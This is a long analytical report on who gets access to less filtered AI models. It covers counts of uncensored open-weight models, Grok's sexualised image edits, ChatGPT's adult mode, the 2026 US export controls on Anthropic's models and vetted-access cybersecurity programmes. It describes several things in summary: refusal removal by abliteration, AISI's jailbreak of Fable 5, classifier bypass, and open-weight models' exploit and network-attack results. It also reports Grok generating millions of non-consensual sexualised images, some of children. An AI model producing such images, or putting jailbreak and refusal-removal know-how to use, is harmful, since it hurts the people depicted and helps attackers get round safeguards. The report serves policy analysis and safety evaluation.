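Project Glasswing and Daybreak limit models with weaker filters to people the developer has checked, but other lightly filtered models have been open to everyone. Anybody can download an uncensored open-weight model, and in early January 2026 anybody on the social network X could ask the chatbot Grok to undress a person in a photograph. OpenAI has also planned a version of ChatGPT that writes erotica for adults, which would check the user's age but not their purpose.

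### How many uncensored models there are

People who remove a model's refusals often publish the result. Three studies have counted such models on the largest public repository of open-weight models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used each model's description, training data and the models it came from to infer whether it lacked safeguards. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, separated original altered models from repackaged copies, which other people have usually compressed to run on home computers.

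| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had refusal training | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repository entries with signs of weakened safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original models with refusals deliberately removed | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repackaged copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |

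The totals differ partly because each study defines "uncensored" differently. The most downloaded model in Lin's count, at nearly 20 million, is a general-purpose model that its developer released without safeguards. Other developers build on it, so its popularity is poor evidence of demand for harmful answers. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also finds models for writing fiction. 10a Labs used a narrower definition, but it relied on an AI model to sort the search results, and nobody checked the sorting.

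All three studies found rapid growth. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month before an automated removal tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that the repository listed over 6,000 models altered by abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024.

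More models don't necessarily mean more users. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for all the entries in his study combined, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model. The repository doesn't report how many different people download a model, and someone who runs it on a new cloud machine each day may download it daily.

A few accounts supply most of the copies. Five accounts provided about 61% of the downloads Sokhansanj tracked, and 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the repackaged copies. The repository could therefore reduce the supply, though not eliminate it, by acting against a few accounts. One of those three accounts has since disappeared from the repository with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs says copies elsewhere remain available.

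Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 models altered to remove their refusals and to five ordinary open-weight models. The altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. He wrote some of the requests with Chinese regulations in mind, so "unsafe" may include political speech that is legal elsewhere.

### What people do with them

10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. The company classed 411 projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous.

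These labels describe what a project is for, not how people have used it. An AI model assigned the labels, and nobody checked them. The projects had about 11,600 stars (users' bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each, so most probably have few users.

The number of new projects built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new uncensored models, around the same time that the models became easier to install and run. Convenience seems to have mattered more to developers than the number of models available.

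Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications based on uncensored models, which offered erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, hacking help and malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. They also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers to build their own criminal services. The forum activity is direct evidence of criminal interest, but it doesn't show that crimes followed.

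Police sources are more cautious about scale. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) calls the dark web an important hub for language models altered to remove their restrictions, but gives no figure for crimes committed with them. It also cites industry intelligence that fraudsters "frequently rely on public, jailbroken" models, which suggests that many criminals don't need a specially built model.

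The best-documented crimes involve images of child sexual abuse. Europol says offenders often make these images with AI models that run offline, out of reach of content moderation. A suspect arrested in Denmark in 2024 had sold subscriptions to AI-generated abuse images to customers in 29 countries. By the end of the operation in 2025, police had identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests. The three repository studies counted language models, not the image generators typically used for this crime, so their totals don't measure how common it is.

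The evidence on terrorism is anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. The account doesn't show that the model gave usable help or that anyone acted on it.

### Legitimate reasons for wanting a model without refusals

Some of the same models also have ordinary uses. A crime novelist may need a model that will write a convincing murderer, and someone who processes court files needs one that will summarise descriptions of violence. The head of an AI security company told NPR that models without guardrails can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. A counterterrorism researcher added that police could use them to simulate possible attacks.

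Privacy is another reason. A model on the user's own computer can work without an internet connection, so no company can read the conversation. This matters to a doctor with patient notes or a journalist with a confidential source, although a local model with its refusals intact would protect their privacy just as well.

Some people also want to remove political censorship. The second most liked model in Lin's count is a version of a Chinese model that an American company retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. The word "uncensored" is broad enough to cover both this model and tools for fraud.

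The developer of a tool that removes refusals from AI models told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable for AI models. He also argued that unrestricted models would entrench existing power if only the powerful could use them. Vetted access doesn't answer his objection, because the companies he distrusts would do the vetting. It also wouldn't help a dissident who can't safely give a company their name.

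This is a good argument for offering models with different rules, but a weaker one for removing every refusal. Neither a novelist nor a historian asking about a censored massacre needs malware or working instructions for a biological weapon. The common removal methods weaken refusals in general, so someone who wants freedom on one subject usually gets a model that is less restricted on others too.

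### Grok's image editing

On 29 December 2025, X released a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked it to undress people, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions, and many used photographs of real women and children. They could make these requests in public by tagging Grok, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. Grok posted the images on X, where outsiders could count them.

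The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly between 29 December and 9 January. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH used AI to help classify the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives an estimate of about three million sexualised images.

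CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children, which corresponds to roughly 100 images in its sample. Relative to the estimates, sampling error is small for the total (about 30,000 images either way) and larger for the images of children (about 4,500 either way), both at 95% confidence. These margins don't include classification mistakes, such as misjudging a person's age from a picture.

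The total counts images rather than victims. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, and one victim may appear in many images. But CCDH counted only public posts on X, so it missed anything people made privately.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) puts Grok's output at more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimates that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH's higher share of 65% also includes images of men and children. Its figure for women alone was similar, at almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

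### Payment as a gate

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January, Newswav reports. According to Particle.news, X and xAI also blocked the feature where it was illegal and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Despite the limits on X, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

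Outside pressure seems to have driven these changes. In *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, Thubron writes that xAI faced threats of legal action and bans in some regions, and that the controversy forced it to act. In February, a US House committee entered the New York Times article into its record.

CCDH's sample ended on the day the payment rule began, so it doesn't measure how much the rule reduced the number of images. X added technical limits five days later, which suggests either the company or its critics thought requiring payment was not enough.

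A payment requirement can deter casual users, and it links an account to a card, which may help police trace an offender. But the company can't tell from a payment what the user intends. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner can subscribe as easily as a fashion photographer can. For edited photographs, the company also can't tell whether the person pictured agreed, which is the most important fact.

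Payment also fails to deter people who badly want the forbidden material. In the Danish case, customers paid for the abuse images despite the risk of prison. A company that charges for a feature also earns money from harmful use, which gives it a reason not to check closely how people use it.

Checking users' purposes, as the vetted cybersecurity programmes do, would also work badly here. X would have needed proof of consent from everyone in millions of photographs. Blocking the edits for all users is more practical, and it hinders honest users much less than a block on security research would, because few people have a legitimate need to undress a stranger in a photograph.

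### Erotica for adults

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025. The company planned to launch it that December, postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, and then put it on indefinite hold in March 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, reported in September that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

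The plan would have covered images and video as well as text. The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age* reports that OpenAI was expected to allow erotica and violent depictions in all three, while still banning deepfakes and non-consensual content. In *OpenAI May Roll Out ChatGPT Adult Mode In 2026*, Divya (2025) expected the mode to be off by default and available only to paying subscribers.

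OpenAI did introduce the age check that the adult mode would need. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has estimated whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how and when they use the account and how long it has existed. If it classifies the user as a minor, it limits sexual and violent content. An adult misclassified as a minor can upload an identity document, or send a selfie to an outside company that estimates age.

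Some adults have complained that ChatGPT treats them as teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. Complaints don't show how often this happens, and they are unlikely to reveal the more serious mistake of treating teenagers as adults, because those teenagers have little reason to complain.

Suppose 100,000 of a million users are minors, and the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would wrongly restrict 45,000 adults, who could appeal, and give 10,000 minors access to adult content. As with the classifiers that block harmful requests, a stricter setting would let fewer minors through but restrict more adults.

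Recognising a minor also protects them only if the stricter version of the chatbot works. In August 2026, OpenAI began moving every under-18 it could detect to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and implied feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). In October, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that tests by the non-profit Common Sense Media found the service's guardrails were not working as promised. The tests didn't measure how accurately OpenAI detects age.

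OpenAI defends the adult mode with "the principle of treating adults like adults". The argument is strong for fiction, because adults may legally read erotica elsewhere and an invented story harms no real person. It is weaker for realistic images, because the company would also have to keep real people's faces out of them.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's former head of product policy, opposed the mode from inside the company, and investors worried about it after the Grok affair. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides. An age check doesn't protect vulnerable adults, since a lonely or suicidal 40-year-old passes it. To protect them, OpenAI would need to notice signs of distress or dependence during conversations, which means monitoring some of the most private things people write.

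### What can be counted and what can't

A sexualised picture that Grok makes of a real person without their consent can harm that person even if nobody does anything further with it, so counting such pictures comes close to counting harmful acts. CCDH and the New York Times could estimate the scale within weeks.

A model's answer about hacking or weapons hurts nobody until someone manages to use it. Even then, investigators may find the stolen data or the malicious program but have no way to tell which model helped, especially if it ran on a private computer.

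If criminals used uncensored models in 20 serious attacks, and investigators had a 2% chance of identifying the model in each case, there would be a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that they identified the model in none of them. A lack of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that uncensored models are harmless. But millions of downloads don't show that attacks took place.

The harm from erotica is hard to measure for another reason. The same story can be harmless to one reader and harmful to another, so researchers would learn little from counting stories. They would have to follow the readers over time, including minors whom the age check missed.

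How well outsiders can measure a harm depends on where the model runs as well as the type of harm. Abuse images that offenders make offline are just as harmful in themselves as those Grok posted, but outsiders can't sample them. Police learn of them through investigations, so the count of 273 suspects in the Danish case reflects one operation's findings and doesn't show how common the crime is.

Grok's numbers are strong evidence that people will misuse a free tool on a large scale when it needs no skill. They can't be used to predict how many people would attempt a cyberattack or build a weapon with an unfiltered model, because far fewer people want to do either and both are much harder. For those harms, controlled tests and trials are better evidence than the number of known cases.

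## Governments as gatekeepers and as customers

AI companies choose the customers for their less filtered models, but in 2026 the US government began to influence that choice. In June it barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and later that month it had OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The government is also a customer, and the Pentagon has demanded looser terms of use than Anthropic would accept.

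A government's roles as gatekeeper and customer can conflict. In spring 2026 the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to roughly 70 more companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials were concerned about security, but they also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors and worried that more users would leave less for the government. Some companies may therefore have had to wait for a defensive tool partly because federal agencies wanted to use it too.

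### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

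| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
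| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI's date for the public launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 10 September | Bloomberg reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency has Mythos 5 |

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He seems to have named a general danger without giving evidence that these two models created it. Anthropic also complained, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that the letter lacked specific details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

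The evidence was apparently the Amazon researchers' report. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In its first statement, Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all previously known. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in that statement, but described it in its account of 30 June.

British testers had found a more serious problem. Xander Davies, who leads red teaming at AISI, said his team needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes let the model carry out several steps of a malicious task. Davies announced this on the day Anthropic released Fable 5, but it is unclear whether the finding influenced the order.

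Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, mentions another possible reason for the order, a claim that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. If the claim is true, access controls on the less filtered model failed, and better filters on Fable 5 would not have prevented this. In its own accounts of the order, Anthropic mentions only the bypass of Fable 5.

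### Which claims outsiders checked

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could match Fable 5's results in the Amazon report. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so Chinese intelligence would not have needed Fable 5 to write the exploit demonstration. But the government may have worried that the technique could unlock other capabilities, which Anthropic's tests did not cover.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. It shows how people who defend software viewed the order, but it isn't a separate check of the evidence. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request and sided with the company, said she was the only outside expert to have read it, so few if any of the signatories can have read it.

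Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer, because all existing safeguards have such weaknesses. This is a good argument against treating every bypass as an emergency. But a bypass can matter more on Fable 5 than on a weaker model, because Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its filters. The government could reasonably hold such a model to a stricter standard, though it would need evidence that the bypass gave users access to those abilities.

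To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but may not block others as reliably. The classifier probably did little to keep the reported help from attackers, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers, but gave no figure.

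The figure of over 99% comes from Anthropic. Anthropic cites an outside check by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but that check concerned the safeguards in general. If CAISI did think as highly of the old safeguards as Anthropic reports, that also weakens the case for suspending the model over them.

### Nationality as a test of trust

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other specialists doubted that it applied. People outside the United States use Fable 5 remotely without receiving a copy, and export rules do not control remote access. The Commerce Department did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority.

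The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would be a large change for a public product, because an email address and a payment card don't reveal a person's citizenship.

Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. Under the June order, a German engineer protecting a hospital could not use Fable 5 without a licence, but an American criminal could have used it if Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality. The rule fits the government's fear of foreign military intelligence somewhat better. But a foreign agency could use a stolen American account or a company set up to hide its owner, and Anthropic and Google have both described commercial versions of these tricks.

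### How the government restored access

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and institutions, many of them already in Project Glasswing. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Companies not on the approved list still needed a licence to give foreigners access. For the approved organisations, then, access depended on the government's approval of the employer rather than on the employee's nationality.

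The less filtered model returned first, four days before the government cleared the public version. This makes sense if officials trusted the approved organisations more than they trusted Fable 5's filters. But John Coleman, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, told Reuters that nobody knew how the government picked the companies or why it excluded everyone else.

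Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. He attached conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

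Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company engineers on hand. It promised to report serious jailbreaks to officials and share the new safeguards it builds in response. These commitments could produce better outside evidence about filters than existed in June, particularly if the testers publish their results.

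### Voluntary review and the launch of GPT-5.6

A week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The agencies must also develop a classified test of cyber capability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

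A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It can also work with the government to choose those partners. Trump's order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

This part of the order doesn't authorise the government to require a licence before a developer releases a model. A White House official later described the order as barring mandatory licensing, but its wording doesn't stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic ten days later.

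OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before the new process existed. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a preview with about 20 companies on 26 June.

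Accounts differ on how much control the government had. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Fortune (2026) reports that the preview's customers had government approval and that OpenAI described the process as sending names and receiving feedback.

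After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

The official may be right legally, but OpenAI had good reason to comply, because two weeks earlier the government had threatened its main competitor, Anthropic, with criminal penalties. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which suggests that refusing a request may lead to an order.

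OpenAI accepted the limited launch but objected to making it permanent. It argued that government control of access keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was reasonable but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer.

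Unlike the companies' own programmes, the preview required customers to pass vetting even to use a filtered model. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its "critical" level for cyber capability and trained the model to refuse prohibited requests, with classifiers as a further check. Limiting access gave testers time to look for weaknesses while few people could exploit them, but it also delayed access for millions of people who had no interest in hacking.

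### Joint review of vetted users

Since October 2026, Anthropic has worked with the US government to review in depth every application for Specialized Access, the least restricted tier of its vetted-access programme for cybersecurity.

Officials may know things about an applicant that Anthropic can't find out, for example that a security company secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. Their knowledge could help Anthropic catch some false applications that its own document checks would miss. But Anthropic describes the review only as collaboration, so it's unclear whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise. An electricity company in another country may therefore depend partly on US officials' judgement when it wants to test its own grid with the least restricted model.

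The government does not have the same published role in the lower tiers, and requiring the same review for every defender would probably slow the programme considerably.

### Allies without access

The June order also affected foreign governments' defenders. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been seeking access to Mythos for months. On 2 June, the Financial Times reported that ENISA and NATO had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). After the order, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ENISA was cut off.

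ENISA probably had no working access to lose. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes an offer Anthropic made in late May, followed by months of negotiation over the type and scope of access. By that account, the US restrictions complicated an unfinished deal. Either way, the European agency had to wait while some early testers, including the US companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

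ENISA had received Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than two months after the Commerce Department lifted its controls. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic hadn't given Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AISI either, although AISI had been among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

Excluding an allied testing institute, unlike excluding an ordinary customer, reduces outside testing of a model. AISI produced some of the best outside evidence about Fable 5's weaknesses within days of getting access. If it can't test a new model, the public has to rely more on the developer and on US government testers, and attackers may find problems that AISI would have reported.

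American agencies lost access too. GovConWire reports that parts of the NSA could no longer use Mythos 5 after the order. Senator Mark Warner had caused alarm by saying the NSA's director had described Mythos as breaking into classified systems. A US official later explained that this referred to authorised tests of the government's own networks. The order therefore interrupted the kind of defensive work Glasswing was meant to support.

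### Contracts with government customers

As customers, governments may want fewer technical filters, fewer contractual limits, or both. A filter stops the model from giving an answer, while a contract restricts what the customer may do with the answers. The contract works only if the customer complies or the supplier can discover a breach.

Anthropic has loosened some technical limits for government work. In 2025 it introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. TechRadar reports that Anthropic modified them to "refuse less" when they handle classified information. This helps intelligence analysts, who routinely work with material that an ordinary model might refuse to handle. Government red teams can also apply for Red Team Access, on conditions similar to those for companies' in-house teams.

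Anthropic has also allowed some government agencies contractual exceptions to its general usage policy. When it described this arrangement in an earlier policy statement, it kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. An agency could therefore have a model that refuses less and still have agreed not to use it for certain purposes.

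The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about these contractual limits. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

A filter could not have settled the surveillance question. A request to find patterns in phone records, for example, might look the same whether the records belong to one suspect under a court order or to a million people suspected of nothing. Only the customer knows where the records came from. A classifier that blocked all such requests would also stop lawful investigations, so Anthropic also wanted a promise about how the model would be used.

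The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it may do, and that a private supplier should not decide which lawful military operations are acceptable. This argument has some force in a democracy, where voters can remove a government but not a company's management. A military also takes a risk if it depends on a supplier that can object during a crisis to how its product is used.

Anthropic argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. It also had reason to doubt that the law gave enough protection, because many surveillance laws predate AI that can easily combine and analyse records on millions of people. A contract would add limits where the law is out of date. But Anthropic may be largely unable to check what an agency does on a classified network, so even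 a strict contract would depend heavily on the Pentagon's good faith.

After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk", which bars military contractors from using its AI on Pentagon work. Reuters described this as retaliation, while the Pentagon cited national security. The designation fits the worry about depending on an uncooperative supplier, but other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's products. The NSA was using Mythos through Glasswing, and the White House worried about whether there would be enough computing capacity for its own access.

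There is no public proof that this dispute led to the June export controls. OpenAI also faced restrictions that month, which makes it less likely that the government acted only out of hostility to Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic received an order backed by penalties. Amodei's reported refusal to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily could explain the difference, as could bad relations from the Pentagon dispute.

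When the export controls ended, Thomas and colleagues still called Anthropic's relationship with the US government particularly tense, and Bove described an uneasy truce. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid open conflict. By October, Anthropic and the government were reviewing vetted users together. This cooperation covers cybersecurity and doesn't mean Anthropic has accepted the Pentagon's terms on surveillance or weapons.

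### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest legal duties on the safety of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk have had to test them against attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Developers can largely choose how to reduce the risks, and the Act does not require a particular classifier or refusal rate.

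An EU code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, gives examples of suitable safeguards. These include filtering requests and answers, training a model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The code doesn't set out which professions or organisations qualify for fewer filters.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The Act doesn't require a vetted-access programme or define who may join one, but a developer that promised one in its framework could face penalties for ignoring the promise.

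Trump's order of 2 June lets the government help choose early users of covered models, but only if the developer agrees. It has no provision on which filters may be removed for those users. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, with decisions based on technical facts. Lutnick's list of trusted organisations came closer to a legal rule on access to a less filtered model, because companies not on the list still needed a licence to let foreigners use Mythos 5. He withdrew the licence requirement four days after approving the list.

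## Whether vetted access is a meaningful safeguard

The law mostly leaves AI developers to decide who may use a model with fewer filters, so whether vetted access protects anyone depends largely on how their programmes work.

The theory behind these programmes is older than Project Glasswing. In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed "differential access", a strategy of shaping who can use AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who helped to develop the idea, explain in *Beyond Glasswing* that a developer has to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers and get useful ones to defenders, who may lack the money or staff to adopt them.

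The institute's framework gives developers three options. They can encourage everyone to use a model with modest abilities. They can manage access to a riskier model. Organisations would get more access if they can keep the model secure and if their failure would hurt many others, as with the makers of operating systems. For the most dangerous abilities, developers can deny access by default and admit only a few defenders. The institute advises against shutting out defenders altogether, because they would be unprepared if an attacker stole the model or built a similar one.

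### The case for vetting users

Supporters of vetted access argue first that it gives defenders time to fix flaws. AI now finds flaws faster than people can fix them, and a hasty fix can cause damage, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports in 2024. Anthropic expects powerful models to favour defenders in the long run, because developers will use them to remove flaws before they ship new code. But it thinks attackers could gain more in the short run if AI companies release such models carelessly. On this view, vetted access is a temporary measure to limit that short-run risk.

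The second argument is that a developer can trace and cut off users it has identified. OpenAI says wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. An identity check covers only the first of these. It also deters only people who fear being caught, which may not include a foreign intelligence service or a thief using somebody else's account.

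Vetted access can also make strict public filters easier to justify, because it gives professionals another way to get their work done. In OpenAI's published example, the message that blocked a request also told the user how to apply for trusted access. But this only works if professionals can apply. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately broad cyber filters, it had no date for a programme that would let professionals apply for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. The programme opened in October, so for about four months most security professionals outside Glasswing faced the strict filters and had no way to apply for the stronger model.

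### Open-weight models catch up

Restricting a hosted model doesn't stop anyone who can download an equally capable one and remove its refusals. Vetted access therefore protects only until open-weight models become as capable, and several groups have tried to measure how long that takes.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its general capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

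*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of two open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older closed models. AISI used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It estimated that the open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

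| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Ee and Kraprayoon, June 2026 | Past trends for open-weight models | About 8 months |

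On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, so its lag there was longer than AISI's headline range. AISI also warned that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Later tests suggest that the jump has been hard to match. In July AISI and the US government's testing centre examined Kimi K3, another Chinese model, shortly before its developer planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the leading closed models built exploits that took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the best American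 models 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so this is roughly the gap between Kimi K3 and what a vetted customer could use, and the public versions would have helped less.

Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help once someone gave it a way in.

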